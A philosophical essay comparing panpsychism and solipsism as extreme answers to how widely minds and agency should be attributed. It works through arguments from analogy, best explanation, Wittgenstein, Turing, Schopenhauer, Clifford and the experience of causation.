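# Panpsychism, solipsism and how widely to attribute minds and agency

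## What do panpsychists and solipsists claim about minds and agents?

Panpsychism is the view that mentality is a fundamental feature of the world and occurs throughout nature. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists, or that it is the only mind one can know to exist. Each person is certain of their own mind and has to decide, usually without noticing, how widely to attribute minds beyond it. Panpsychism and solipsism are the extreme answers to that question. A parallel question arises about agency, the pursuit of goals, and its answer can differ.

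A solipsist attributes a mind only to himself or herself, while most panpsychists attribute minds even to electrons, though not to rocks. Many people would attribute minds to other people, hesitate over insects, and say that thermostats, rocks and electrons have none. Whether something has goals is a separate question. A thermostat turns the heating on and off to hold a room at a set temperature, and it is natural to talk about what it is trying to do, though hardly anyone supposes that it feels the cold.

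### Experience, thought and agency

The word "mind" is too broad here, so narrower terms are useful. A thing has experience, or is conscious, when there is something it is like to be that thing, however simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, this is the dominant definition in contemporary analytic philosophy. A mouse in pain meets it if the pain feels like something to the mouse, whether or not the mouse can remember the pain or think about it.

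On the traditional view, a thought is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Many philosophers doubt that any non-human animal has thoughts in that sense.

Agency is acting on information in pursuit of goals, and philosophers disagree about how much more it requires. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats it as a matter of degree along five dimensions. The least demanding is having a goal, which means aiming for some state in many kinds of situation and maintaining it when something disturbs it. Bacteria have goals in this sense because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli. A table doesn't, because it doesn't move, and neither does a pocket calculator, which does sums but doesn't keep seeking out any state. The most demanding dimension is acting for reasons. On Dung's account, a system can do this if it has beliefs and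 can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Humans can, and perhaps some clever animals can too. The remaining dimensions are autonomy, planning, and efficacy, which is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton take a similar view in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), which lists seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, attaching expected values to the available actions, and learning from surprising results. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of this, and a sponge larva has a bit more. The larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a modest kind of agent. People who disagree about whether something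 is an agent may therefore have different degrees of agency in mind.

Experience, thought and agency don't have to occur together. Someone in dreamless sleep experiences nothing and does nothing but still believes that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, so thought, at least in the sense of standing belief, can exist without the other two. A chess program is sometimes easier to understand if one credits it with the goal of capturing the queen, and crediting it with that goal doesn't require it to experience anything. Experience on its own is harder to illustrate, because the animals that most clearly feel things also act. But one can imagine, without obvious contradiction, a creature that only ever feels a faint, steady warmth, which it neither likes nor dislikes and can do nothing about. Some panpsychists have something similar in mind for the electron. Locked-in syndrome is a partial example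 from real life, since on Dung's account people who can communicate only by moving their eyes have lost efficacy and kept everything else.

Whether agency requires experience is contested. Dung assumes that something can act, even for reasons, without experience, but admits that this is controversial and may turn out to be false. It is also easy to infer a mind from agency without an argument. Thales, at the start of Greek philosophy, noticed that magnets can move themselves and concluded that they have minds, though self-movement is at best a sign of agency.

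### Panpsychism and its kinds

Panpsychists need only claim that some fundamental physical entities, such as quarks or photons, have mental states. The word "panpsychism" literally means that everything has a mind, but people who call themselves panpsychists rarely believe that. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, remarks that they are not committed to the Eiffel Tower, the city of Canberra or the number two having a mind.

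Panpsychists differ over which mental states are fundamental and ubiquitous. Pancognitivists say thought is, and panexperientialists say experience is. The joke about electrons with hopes and dreams applies to pancognitivism, which had a few defenders in the past but now gets little serious attention. Nearly all the current debate is about experience, so "panpsychism" below means panexperientialism. A closely related view, panprotopsychism, holds that the basic features of matter are not themselves experiences but would, in the right combinations, account for experience in a way that someone who knew enough could work out in advance.

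Panpsychists also disagree about where fundamental experience is found. Micropsychists place it in the smallest things and hope to explain human and animal consciousness from the bottom up. This fits what the philosopher Sam Coleman calls "smallism", the idea that a table, for example, is the way it is because its particles are the way they are. Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious, and usually that particles and people depend on that whole. Gustav Fechner and Josiah Royce held such views in the nineteenth century. A cosmopsychist can therefore be a panpsychist while denying that an electron has any experience of its own.

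Micropsychists hold that there is experience all through a rock, because the rock's fundamental parts have it. Outsiders often miss that this doesn't imply there is something it is like to be the rock. Similarly, a crowd of ten thousand people contains ten thousand minds, but people don't infer that the crowd has a mind of its own. Alfred North Whitehead, a leading panpsychist of the twentieth century, offered a reason why rocks differ from animals. He thought that in lifeless matter the tiny mind-like activities of the basic events thwart one another and average out to almost nothing, whereas a living body coordinates them. The main difficulty for micropsychists is the combination problem, which is to explain in detail how many small subjects of experience could make up one larger subject.

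A typical micropsychist would say that they themselves are conscious, that other people are too, and that insects probably are. They would say that thermostats and rocks probably aren't conscious as wholes, but that electrons are. This pattern is strange, and professional philosophers may sometimes overlook it. Conscience and Consciousness' *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), a blog post on a survey of philosophers, points out an apparent inconsistency in the results. Only 2% accepted or leaned towards the view that particles are conscious, far fewer than accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. Cosmopsychists, and panprotopsychists who chose the nearest label, could account for some of the gap but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

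Panpsychists can attribute experience to something without attributing agency to it. A micropsychist can hold that an electron has experience but deny that it pursues anything. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on panpsychism allows that the consciousness of the cosmos might be too incoherent to support thinking or acting. Some panpsychists also attribute will or agency widely, which requires further argument. Arthur Schopenhauer thought that what each person finds on looking inward is will, and concluded that will is the inner nature of everything. Philip Goff has defended the view that the cosmos responds to value, as part of an attempt to explain why the laws of physics are suitable for life. He uses the name pan-agentialism for the view that free agent causation is fundamental and ubiquitous.

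### Solipsism and its kinds

Solipsists hold that there could not have been any minds other than their own, because "pain" simply means "my pain". The usual slogan for solipsism, "I am the only mind which exists", doesn't fully define this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* gives the example of the sole survivor of a nuclear holocaust, who could correctly believe the slogan without being a solipsist, since the survivor believes there were other minds before the holocaust.

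Metaphysical solipsism is the claim that only one's own mind exists. Epistemic solipsism is the weaker claim that only one's own mind can be known to exist, so other minds may still exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* also describes a conceptual version, on which one's own mind is the only mind one can even think about. The epistemic version is the tempting one, because people seem to know their own feelings directly and other people's only through what they say and do. A. J. Ayer pointed out that telepathy wouldn't remove this difference, because if someone came to have another person's experience, it would then be their own.

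The corresponding claim about agency is "I act for reasons, and all else is mechanism". It also has a metaphysical form (nothing else acts for reasons) and an epistemic one (nobody can know whether anything else does). It differs from solipsism about experience, since someone could grant that other people have inner lives and still hold that physical causes alone determine what they do. In 1984 the philosopher Robert Pargetter listed a similar view among the rivals to the ordinary belief in other minds, namely that I am unique in having mental states that cause my behaviour. Pargetter thought it implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because its defender would have to explain why one human being acts for reasons while billions of similar ones don't.

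Almost no one in the European tradition has defended solipsism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no great philosopher has espoused it, though many should have, given their other commitments. Since Descartes, many philosophers have held that people learn what thinking and feeling are from their own case, and it is difficult to get from there to anyone else's. Descartes avoided solipsism by arguing that God is no deceiver and so would not have given human beings a false natural belief in a shared world. Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that Descartes's framework should be abandoned because it leads to solipsism. In this tradition, solipsism is where doubt leads if nothing stops it, to a demon who has arranged for everyone else to be an automaton.

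The nearest thing to a real defence of solipsism comes from Ratnakīrti, an eleventh-century Buddhist scholar and idealist at the monastery of Vikramaśīla in India. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, he held that whatever appears in awareness is identical with awareness, and that nothing exists outside it. Dharmakīrti, an earlier philosopher in the same tradition, had argued by analogy that since other people behave as I do, and I am a mind, they must be minds too. Elisa Freschi, in the Indian Philosophy Blog's *Solipsism in Sanskrit philosophy* (2023), reconstructs Ratnakīrti's rebuttal as a demand that idealists be consistent. They gave up external objects because nobody ever grasps them apart from experience. Nobody grasps other minds apart from experience either, so idealists should give those up too.

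Ratnakīrti's argument is a good one against Dharmakīrti, but it's less clear whether its conclusion is solipsism. According to one reply to Freschi, a solipsist thinks everything is *my* mind, whereas Ratnakīrti recognises no "me" who could own it. Freschi herself notes that he accepts other minds at the level of everyday convention. Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, takes Ratnakīrti to be addressing the conceptual problem of how one could even conceive of another mind, and Dharmakīrti to be addressing the epistemological problem. Freschi also counts the Advaita Vedānta school as solipsist, since on its view only brahman exists and the appearance of other minds is due to illusion. This stretches the word further, because a single mind that isn't any particular person's looks more like cosmopsychism without the smaller minds.

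### Is there a fact to get right?

Solipsists and panpsychists both assume realism, the view that whether a thing has a mind is a fact about that thing. The demon's automata are frightening only if they lack something and an observer could fail to notice. Interpretivists deny realism. They hold that attributing a mind or a goal to something means adopting a way of describing its behaviour, and that the description is justified if it works. The best-known version concerns beliefs and desires and comes from Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of describing things the intentional stance.

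To decide whether a thermostat has a goal, a realist asks whether anything about the thermostat amounts to having one, while an interpretivist asks whether supposing it has one helps anyone predict or understand it better. Dung takes an intermediate position, using the interpretivist's test for minimal goals but holding that what passes the test is an objective pattern in the behaviour that exists whether or not anyone observes it.

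A person can give different answers about experience and agency. Interpretivism about experience is hard to believe, because a burn hurts before anyone has described it. But it is easy to be an interpretivist about a thermostat's goals, since there seems to be so little to them beyond what the thermostat does.

Realists need not think that every case has a yes-or-no answer, either. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, finds three answers to his title question initially plausible: yes, no, and neither. Someone who answers "neither" might think that consciousness, like baldness, has no sharp boundary. That would still be a claim about snails, and its truth would not depend on how observers choose to talk.

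### States, rules and attractors

Many things without minds end up in the same state again and again, which is awkward for the interpretivist's test for goals. Mathematicians describe this behaviour in terms of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything that one can describe with a state and a rule for how that state changes over time.

Take a cup of coffee in a room at 20°C. The state is a single number, the temperature of the coffee. As a rough update rule, suppose that in each minute the coffee loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. Writing T(n) for the temperature after n minutes:

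T(n+1) = T(n) − 0.1 × (T(n) − 20)

Coffee that starts at 80° cools to 74° after one minute, 68.6° after two and about 22.5° after half an hour. Iced coffee that starts at 5° warms to 6.5°, then 7.85°, and approaches 20° from below. Coffee that starts at exactly 20° stays there. So 20° is an attractor, a state towards which the system moves from many starting points (here, from all of them). An attractor can also be a set of states, such as the regular swing that a clock's pendulum returns to after a nudge.

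If the coffee is reheated, it cools back to 20°. It reaches one state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance, which seems to fit Dung's minimal sense of having a goal, yet nobody thinks the coffee wants to be at 20°. Dung could reply that talk of wanting adds nothing here, as with the calculator, because the cooling rule already gives every temperature. Chai and Railton would look at how the system works. They observe that a grain of sand in a current and a swimming larva may trace similar paths, but the larva uses outside information and its own resources to get something done. The thermostat is difficult for both replies because it has a sensor and a switch, which the coffee lacks, but a rule about as short as the coffee's is enough to predict what it will do.

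## Does rejecting solipsism commit us to minds everywhere?

Nearly everyone rejects solipsism, and some philosophers have thought that this commits us to more than people notice. If other people have an inner side that no observer can see, it is hard to say why a dog, a beetle or even a stone should lack one. Whether we must go that far depends on why we believe in other people's minds. A reason based on what people say and do stops applying somewhere in the series from other people through mice, insects and thermostats to rocks and electrons, whereas a reason that applies to anything that exists would commit us to minds everywhere.

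### Mill's argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason in 1865. He was answering Thomas Reid, who had claimed that if a mind is nothing more than a series of feelings, then I am alone in the universe. Mill replied that the evidence for other minds is the same whatever a mind consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his reasoning, the argument from analogy, as the traditional answer to the sceptic. In steps, it goes like this:

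1. In my own case, certain changes in my body (a burn, say) lead to feelings, and the feelings lead to behaviour such as crying out.
2. In my own case, the change would not lead to the behaviour without the feeling in between.
3. Other people have bodies like mine, and when the same changes happen to their bodies, the same behaviour follows.
4. So something connects the change with the behaviour in them too. Either it is a feeling, as in me, or it is something else and they are automata.
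5. Supposing that it is a feeling brings other people under a law that I already know to hold of myself, and nothing obliges me to invent a second law for them.
6. So other people probably have feelings.

Mill compared the fifth step to Newton's reasoning about gravity. Newton only had to show that the force that brings down an apple would also hold the planets in their orbits, without proving that no other force could.

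The second step is weaker than it looks, because some of the behaviour that people take as a sign of pain doesn't depend on pain. For example, a hand jerks back from a hot stove before the person feels pain. The philosopher Alec Hyslop, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued more generally that it is invalid to infer like causes from like effects, because your behaviour might have a purely physical cause even if mine doesn't. He preferred to infer like effects from like causes. Physical states of my body cause my experiences, and other people's bodies are in similar states, so those states cause similar experiences in them.

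This repair changes how far the argument extends. Mill required a similar body and similar behaviour. A mouse has nerves and a brain, and it squeals and licks a burnt paw, so the case for the mouse is nearly as good as the case for a person. An insect pulls away from heat, but its nervous system is organised very differently, so the case is weaker. A thermostat fits the bare pattern of the third step, since a change produces behaviour, but its body is nothing like mine. In Hyslop's version, behaviour matters only as a clue to internal processes, so the argument gives no support for a mind in the thermostat, and its support for one in the insect depends on which features of a human brain produce experience. Neither version supports attributing minds to rocks or electrons. The argument weakens gradually across these cases, with no definite cutoff.

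### Reasoning from a single case

The argument rests on one observed mind. The radio programme Philosophy Talk illustrates the problem with two hundred similar cars on a freeway. If I look into one and see a box of tissues on the front seat, it would be rash to conclude that the others have one too. The philosopher John Dupré made the same complaint, saying that someone who had met only one hard rectangular object, a radio, might conclude that all such objects emit noise. He added that the sceptic is asking whether I am typical, so an argument that treats me as typical has assumed the answer.

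A. J. Ayer replied that I have more than one observation to go on, because I have noticed my own mental states countless times and in all sorts of circumstances. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, accepts the argument but rejects this defence of it. However many observations I make, they all come from one individual, and looking into the same car a thousand times won't tell me about the other cars.

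Benham's own defence is that the objection confuses the size of a sample with how representative it is. A chemist can learn about gold from a single lump, because lumps of gold hardly vary. An argument from analogy also has a different form from a generalisation: A resembles B in having the properties w, x and y, and B also has z, so A probably has z. Its strength depends on how many of the similarities bear on z and how few relevant differences there are, not on how many Bs anyone has examined.

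Benham seems right about the form of the argument, but much depends on which similarities are relevant, and he admits that this difficulty remains. Chemists can generalize from a single lump because they have long experience of samples of one element behaving alike. Nobody has a similar record for minds, because nobody has ever checked a mind other than their own. I would want to compare conscious things with unconscious ones to find out whether experience goes with neurons, warm blood or speech.

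I can, however, compare myself awake with myself under a general anaesthetic, and learn from doctors what my brain was doing each time. Ayer's countless occasions are useful after all, because they vary, and the variation is some guide to which features matter. But all of this variation is within one human brain, so it is good evidence about other human brains, decent evidence about mice, and almost no evidence about a creature without a brain.

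Another objection, which the philosopher Don Locke pressed in the 1960s, is that nobody can check the conclusion even in principle. Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied that nobody can refute it either, and that this may offset the disadvantage. But nobody can refute the claim that stones have feelings either, so their reply doesn't help us decide where to stop attributing minds.

### Other minds as the best explanation

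Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what the instruments show, not because they observed one and generalised. Robert Pargetter proposed that belief in other minds has the same justification: mental states are inner states that explain people's behaviour better than anything else does. Rival explanations, such as that God controls other people like puppets or that they have mental states of an entirely different kind from mine, are poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this form of argument is now widely accepted, and David Chalmers doubts that anyone will find a better one.

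Pargetter's argument also covers some cases that analogy doesn't, because it doesn't require a creature to resemble me. It requires only that supposing the creature has a mind would explain what it does. The argument can therefore apply to other species that behave unlike humans, and to people who act or feel very differently from most.

Inference to the best explanation gives weaker support for other people's experiences than for their beliefs and desires. If events in someone's nerves and muscles fully explain why they cried out, adding that the burn hurt explains nothing more, unless the hurting is itself one of those physical events. But "She thinks there is milk in the fridge" explains a walk to the kitchen in eight words, while an explanation in terms of neurons would be unmanageably long even if somebody had it. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk objected to Pargetter's approach that gross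 behaviour isn't enough evidence for another mind unless one adds what one knows from one's own case. This seems right, since someone who had never felt anything would hardly think of pain as a possible explanation. Melnyk concluded that a complete answer to the problem probably has to combine several approaches, and Benham similarly suspects that analogy and best explanation depend on each other.

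The argument from behaviour does not extend as far as panpsychism requires. A thermostat's sensor and switch fully explain what it does, and physicists predict what electrons will do without mentioning feelings. Electrons might still feel something, but anyone who believes they do needs a reason other than their behaviour.

### Wittgenstein's attack and Turing's convention

Both arguments assume that I first learn what pain is by having it and only then ask who else has it. Pargetter hoped to avoid this assumption, but if Melnyk is right, he can't. Norman Malcolm, developing Ludwig Wittgenstein's later ideas, called the assumption the fundamental error.

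Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation comes back. The diarist can check an entry only against the impression that this is the same sensation as before, so whatever seems right will count as right. Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to talk of being right in such a case. If so, a word defined only by attending to a private sensation would have no meaning, and someone who had learned the word "pain" that way couldn't state Mill's first step. Ayer replied that every check, including a public one, ends with somebody simply recognising something, so if recognition can't be relied on in the diary, it can't be relied on anywhere. Philosophers still disagree about which of them was right.

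Wittgenstein replaced inward pointing with what he called criteria. Groaning and nursing a hand help fix the use of the word "pain", rather than being symptoms from which people infer a hidden cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have had trouble saying what a criterion is. It must be looser than logical entailment, because people can fake or hide pain.

On this view, mice and even insects are easy cases. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarked that one can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations. He asked his readers to try to imagine a stone in pain, and then to look at a wriggling fly, where the idea of pain at once finds a foothold. For Wittgenstein, the word "pain" has no use with a stone, not even to say that the stone is free of it. This is a problem for micropsychists, who attribute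 experience to particles whose behaviour offers no such foothold. They can reply that they never said an electron's experience was anything like pain, and that how people learn a word doesn't settle how widely the thing it names occurs.

Alan Turing took a more relaxed view of the problem. In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he considered the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's objection that a machine that wrote a sonnet would equal a brain only if it did so because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be certain that a man thinks is to be that man. He recognized this as solipsism and granted that it might well be the most logical view to hold, but said that it makes communication difficult. Instead of arguing about it forever, people adopt "the polite convention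 that everyone thinks". Turing proposed treating a machine the same way if it could answer questions as well as a person does.

The convention extends to anything that can hold a conversation. That might include a machine but excludes mice and insects, though Turing didn't claim that they lack minds. The convention provides no evidence that anybody thinks. Turing argued that, to be consistent, people who accept conversation as good enough from a stranger shouldn't ask for more from a machine unless they can say what the difference is. Jefferson could have answered that the stranger also has a human body and brain, which count in Mill's argument but aren't part of the convention. One can therefore decline to attribute thought to the machine without becoming a solipsist, whether or not doing so is wise.

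### Schopenhauer's dilemma

More than a century before Turing, Arthur Schopenhauer used the threat of solipsism to support a much larger conclusion. His argument, in section 19 of *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), begins with the odd status of each person's own body. Jonathan Bennett's modern version of the book is titled *The World as Will and Presentation*.

When I raise my arm, I can watch it go up as I might watch a branch move in the wind. In that respect my arm is an object like any other, and Schopenhauer calls it a presentation, meaning something that appears to a knower in space and time and obeys cause and effect. But I also know the movement from the inside, as something I do, and he calls what I know in this way will. He thinks the act of will and the movement of my arm are a single event that I know in two ways, rather than a cause followed by its effect.

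I don't know anything else in two ways. I only see the branch, and I only see other people. Schopenhauer finds two possible explanations:

- My knowledge is special, but my body isn't. It is the same sort of thing as other bodies, and I merely happen to know this one from within.
- My body is special. It alone is both will and presentation, and everything else, other people included, is a phantom with nothing behind the appearance.

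He calls the second option theoretical egoism. Practical egoists treat everybody else as a phantom, and theoretical egoists believe that everybody else is one.

Schopenhauer admits that he can't refute the theoretical egoist. Causal reasoning doesn't help, because it only leads from one appearance to another. If I hear a cry in the next room, I can infer a throat and then go and find it, but the throat is just another appearance. I also can't infer that an effect has the same kind of cause as similar effects in me, which is the gap that Hyslop later found in Mill. But Schopenhauer thinks theoretical egoism isn't worth refuting. He says that nobody outside a madhouse sincerely believes it, and that someone who did would need a cure more than a proof. He compares it to a small frontier fortress that an army can't capture but can safely march past, because the garrison can never come out.

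Setting solipsism aside without refuting it has some support in recent epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of epistemologists, including Alvin Goldman and Robert Nozick, who hold that people can know things without having any answer to a radical sceptic. This approach is reasonable for someone who only wants to conclude that other people have minds, which everybody already believes. Schopenhauer goes much further. He proposes to judge every object by analogy with his own body, so that a stone, considered apart from how it appears to anybody, must have the same inner nature as what he calls will in himself.

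Schopenhauer argues that other bodies must be more than appearances, or the solipsist would be right. In his view, will and presentation are the only things anyone knows of or can conceive, so whatever there is to a stone besides its appearance must be will. He thinks it would be crazy, though, to credit the stone with a motive for falling. Motives and knowledge belong to will as it shows itself in animals and people, and without them, he thinks, what remains is what physics calls force.

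### From other people to stones

There are positions between solipsism and the view that minds are everywhere. If it is false that my body alone has an inner nature, then at least one other body has one, but not necessarily every other body. Someone can hold, without being a solipsist, that people and dogs know themselves from within and that stones have no "within" to know. These intermediate positions are easy to overlook. KantDane21 (2023) started an online discussion, *Argument for establishing the inner nature of appearances/representations*, by asking why a table or a tree should have a subjective side. The first reply moves from the person behind a forum post to a cat stalking a bird, and then to rocks and volcanoes. The only alternative it mentions is thinking that one is terribly special.

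Schopenhauer would presumably ask what a stone is when nobody is looking at it. One answer is that it has some nature of its own that nobody knows. Kant said roughly this about things in themselves, and panprotopsychists today say something similar. Even if Schopenhauer is right that we can't conceive of anything besides will and presentation, a stone's nature may be one we can't conceive. Another answer is that a stone has no hidden nature, and there is nothing more to it than how it resists, falls and reflects light.

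Some modern scholars accept the dilemma much as Schopenhauer left it. John Atwell wrote that we must either extend to the world what we know of ourselves as will or adopt the mad position of the egoist. Julian Young added that refusing to extend will to inorganic nature would leave a sharp division between the organic and the inorganic. But such a division isn't obviously a reason to extend will that far, and Schopenhauer himself called the border between the two the most sharply drawn in nature.

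Özen (2023), in *Schopenhauer on inner awareness and world-understanding*, quotes both scholars and rejects the usual reading of the passage, on which Schopenhauer argues by analogy from his own body to everything else. Özen objects that analogy can yield only a probable similarity, whereas Schopenhauer claims to be certain that the inner nature of all things is identical. The objection has force because the analogy is poor. A stone fills space and is pushed around by other things, as my body is, but it has none of the features that made Mill's argument work for other people.

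Özen proposes instead that the knowledge is partly a priori, meaning that it doesn't rest entirely on observation. His main evidence is a passage from the second volume, in which Schopenhauer considers an animal of a species that nobody has seen before. Schopenhauer holds that, however strange the animal looks, we are sure in advance that it wills to exist, to be well, to live and to reproduce. We are much less sure what it knows, and have to find that out by experience. Analogy then only helps readers to see more clearly something they already knew from their own case.

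To extend the argument from animals to stones, Özen turns to passages where Schopenhauer says that careful observation reveals the will even in lifeless things. Schopenhauer describes a crystal as an attempt at life that fails because it solidifies at once. He also says that anyone who watches a body knocked off balance roll back and forth until it comes to rest immediately feels that something like the basis of life is at work.

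Özen's reading is a persuasive account of what Schopenhauer meant, though Özen grants that Schopenhauer's frequent talk of analogy is confusing. But it gives less reason to believe the conclusion than the reading it replaces, because readers can weigh an analogy, while certainty is no help to those who don't share it. The rolling body is also a poor example, because it is settling into an attractor, just as coffee does when it cools to room temperature. It would strike people as alive whether or not there was anything inside, so the impression is a fact about the people watching. Özen doesn't claim otherwise. On his account, Schopenhauer isn't really trying to convince a sceptic at this point.

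### Clifford's argument from continuity

Schopenhauer doesn't offer a series of small steps from people to stones. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford tried to supply one in the 1870s, when Darwin's theory was new. He too started with the problem of other minds. He said that your feelings can never be objects in my consciousness. When I infer that they exist, I throw them out of my consciousness and recognise them as no part of me. Clifford therefore called things inferred in this way "ejects".

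Clifford accepted ejects in other people, then asked where to stop. Human beings descend from much simpler creatures through a long series of small changes. If consciousness began somewhere along that line, some creature had something utterly different from any physical fact, although its parents had nothing of the kind. Nobody can say where this happened, and Clifford thought it incredible that so enormous a jump had happened anywhere. He concluded that even an amoeba must have something of the same nature as human consciousness, though inconceivably simple. He also believed that living matter had developed out of lifeless matter, so he extended the argument to all matter. A molecule has a small piece of "mind-stuff" but no mind, he wrote, and when molecules come together in the right way, their pieces of mind-stuff combine to form a mind.

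The obvious reply is that many things begin gradually without having existed all along. An observer couldn't have picked out the first generation of dinosaurs that could fly, yet their distant ancestors couldn't fly at all. Nobody can say how many molecules make a liquid, but a single water molecule isn't even slightly liquid.

Clifford could answer that flight and wetness are nothing over and above physical parts in certain arrangements, so it is no surprise that they appear gradually as the arrangement changes. He thought consciousness was a different kind of fact, and that no rearrangement of purely physical parts adds up to it. This is a fair answer, but his argument now depends almost entirely on the claim that consciousness can't come from wholly non-mental ingredients, and very little on evolution. Those who think consciousness is a physical process will reject that claim, and they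 can accept everything in Darwin without believing in mind-stuff.

The continuity is most awkward for people who think consciousness is both something extra and all or nothing. They need a first conscious creature, whose parents were unconscious but almost exactly like it. This might not bother them much, because the first experience could have been extremely faint. A small physical change might have been enough to produce it, so the jump need not have looked enormous from the outside. People who think consciousness has borderline cases, as in the "neither" answer about snails, don't need a first conscious creature.

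### What panpsychism leaves open

Contemporary panpsychists tend to rely less on evolution and more on an argument close to Schopenhauer's. In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that physics describes matter only from the outside, by how things relate to each other and to us, and that whatever has an outside must also have an inside. The only inside each of us is acquainted with is our own, and we find consciousness there, so she suggested that the rest of matter may be conscious too. Horgan, a critic of panpsychism, suspects it of projecting human traits onto nature. Mørch replied that what one person sees as anthropocentrism another may see as anti-exceptionalism, because if everything is conscious, people and animals are no longer strange exceptions to the rest of the universe.

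This argument is better for leaving out the madhouse, but it still generalises from one observed inside to all the others. A dislike of exceptions doesn't justify that generalisation, since nature is full of them. For example, very little of the matter in the universe is alive, and nobody concludes that the rest must be slightly alive. Any force the argument has comes from the lack of another candidate for the inside of matter, which was also Schopenhauer's reason.

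Even if the argument succeeds, it may not solve the problem of other minds, though one might expect it to, because if everything is conscious, other people are. In *Beyond Physicalism*, Horgan asked Mørch whether science would ever solve the problem of solipsism, and she answered that panpsychism doesn't solve it either. A human brain, or some part of it, is conscious as a whole, but a table, like the micropsychist's rock, probably isn't. It is unclear whether insects, jellyfish and plants are like the brain or the table.

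Mørch thinks that studying how consciousness goes with activity in the human brain lets us reasonably infer that animals fairly similar to us are conscious as wholes. But a jellyfish is so different from us that she sees no principled way to decide whether it is similar enough. Mill's argument had the same limit, and panpsychism has not overcome it. She places her hopes in integrated information theory, which is an attempt to derive the physical criteria for consciousness from the structure that experience has for the person having it.

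The difficulty applies to other people as well as to jellyfish. Descartes's demon could make an automaton out of conscious particles as easily as out of any others. Every electron in your neighbour might have some experience while your neighbour, as a whole, has none, just as a table has none. A panpsychist could even believe that his or her own brain is the only thing in the universe that is conscious as a whole. This position is strange but not contradictory, and it is close enough to solipsism that most people would want an argument against it. Panpsychists have to look for that argument where everybody else does, in analogy, explanation or the way people use words.

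Solipsists therefore don't have to say where minds begin, because they stop at their own case. Panpsychists share this advantage only partly. They think experience is in all the ingredients of the world, so they need no boundary there, but they still need one to say whether a particular animal has a mind. Anyone who says that people and mice have minds and that thermostats and stones have nothing mental about them has to explain what makes the difference.

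The candidate tests differ on the jellyfish, which has nerves but no brain. If the test is likeness to a human brain, there is very little reason to think a jellyfish has a mind. The result of Pargetter's test depends on whether supposing that it has a mind makes anything it does easier to explain. The result of Wittgenstein's depends on whether its movements when injured are enough like a wriggling fly's. Turing's convention doesn't apply, since nobody can question a jellyfish. People who take a position between solipsism and panpsychism have to choose one of these tests, or combine several, and then explain why the feature they picked goes with having a mind when they have only been able to check that connection in themselves.

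## Does the experience of acting show that all causes are agents?

The usual arguments for other people's minds rely on behavior such as groaning or nursing a wound, so they don't extend to electrons. But electrons do repel each other, and some philosophers have thought that this alone shows there is something mental about electrons. When I lean on a stuck door, I seem to feel myself making it move. When I watch one billiard ball hit another, I see the first ball arrive and the second one leave, but I don't see the first make the second move. If electrons really make things happen, and I understand what that means only from my own willing, perhaps I should think of an electron's power as something like will.

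Mørch (2019), in *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, traces this reasoning through three centuries and puts it in the following form:

1. All physical things have causal powers.
2. The only causal powers whose nature we can know, or form any positive idea of, are mental.
3. We can know, or form a positive idea of, the nature of the causal powers of physical things.
4. So all physical things have mental properties.

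A causal power is a property of a thing that brings about an effect, so that the effect has to follow unless something interferes. For heat to have the power to melt butter, something about the heat has to make the butter melt, beyond the fact that butter always melts when heated.

The conclusion mentions mental properties but not agency. Whether the argument also supports attributing agency to electrons depends on which human experience one takes as the model for causes in general. Its defenders have disagreed about which to use.

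### Willing, remembering and the thrown stone

Leibniz may have been the first to state the argument explicitly, around 1700. He held that whatever doesn't act doesn't exist, so every real substance must have active power. Our clearest idea of active power comes from our own minds. If other things had a different kind of power, we would have no clear idea of it, and nature would have a break in it, whereas he believed it was continuous. He concluded that all substances have something like sensation and appetite. But he also denied that one substance ever acts on another. The power he had in mind takes a substance from one of its own states to the next, as when one thought leads to another.

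Schopenhauer used the threat of solipsism to argue that everything has will as its inner nature, but he also had a separate argument from causation. Spinoza wrote in a letter that if a stone flying through the air were conscious, it would imagine that it was flying of its own will. He was mocking people who think they are free because they don't know what causes their actions. Schopenhauer replied that the stone would be right. He meant that when we act on a motive, we know from the inside what it is for one thing to cause another, and that we can understand what happens in the stone only by comparing it with our own case.

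Schopenhauer therefore explained force in terms of will. He thought others were mistaken to treat the will as one more force, because that explains the one thing we know immediately in terms of something we know only from outside. He often said that will needn't be conscious, so it isn't obvious that he was a panpsychist. Mørch counts him as one because he seems to have used "consciousness" for a way of knowing things rather than for feeling.

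In a book of 1911, William James wrote that if we took our own experience of activity as the model of causation, we would have to attribute an inner, experiential nature to physical causes too. Elsewhere he called the recesses of feeling the only places where we "catch real fact in the making". Isaac Newton had been more cautious. In a draft of his *Opticks*, he noted that we find in ourselves a power to move our bodies by our thoughts, and inferred only that "we cannot say that all nature is not alive".

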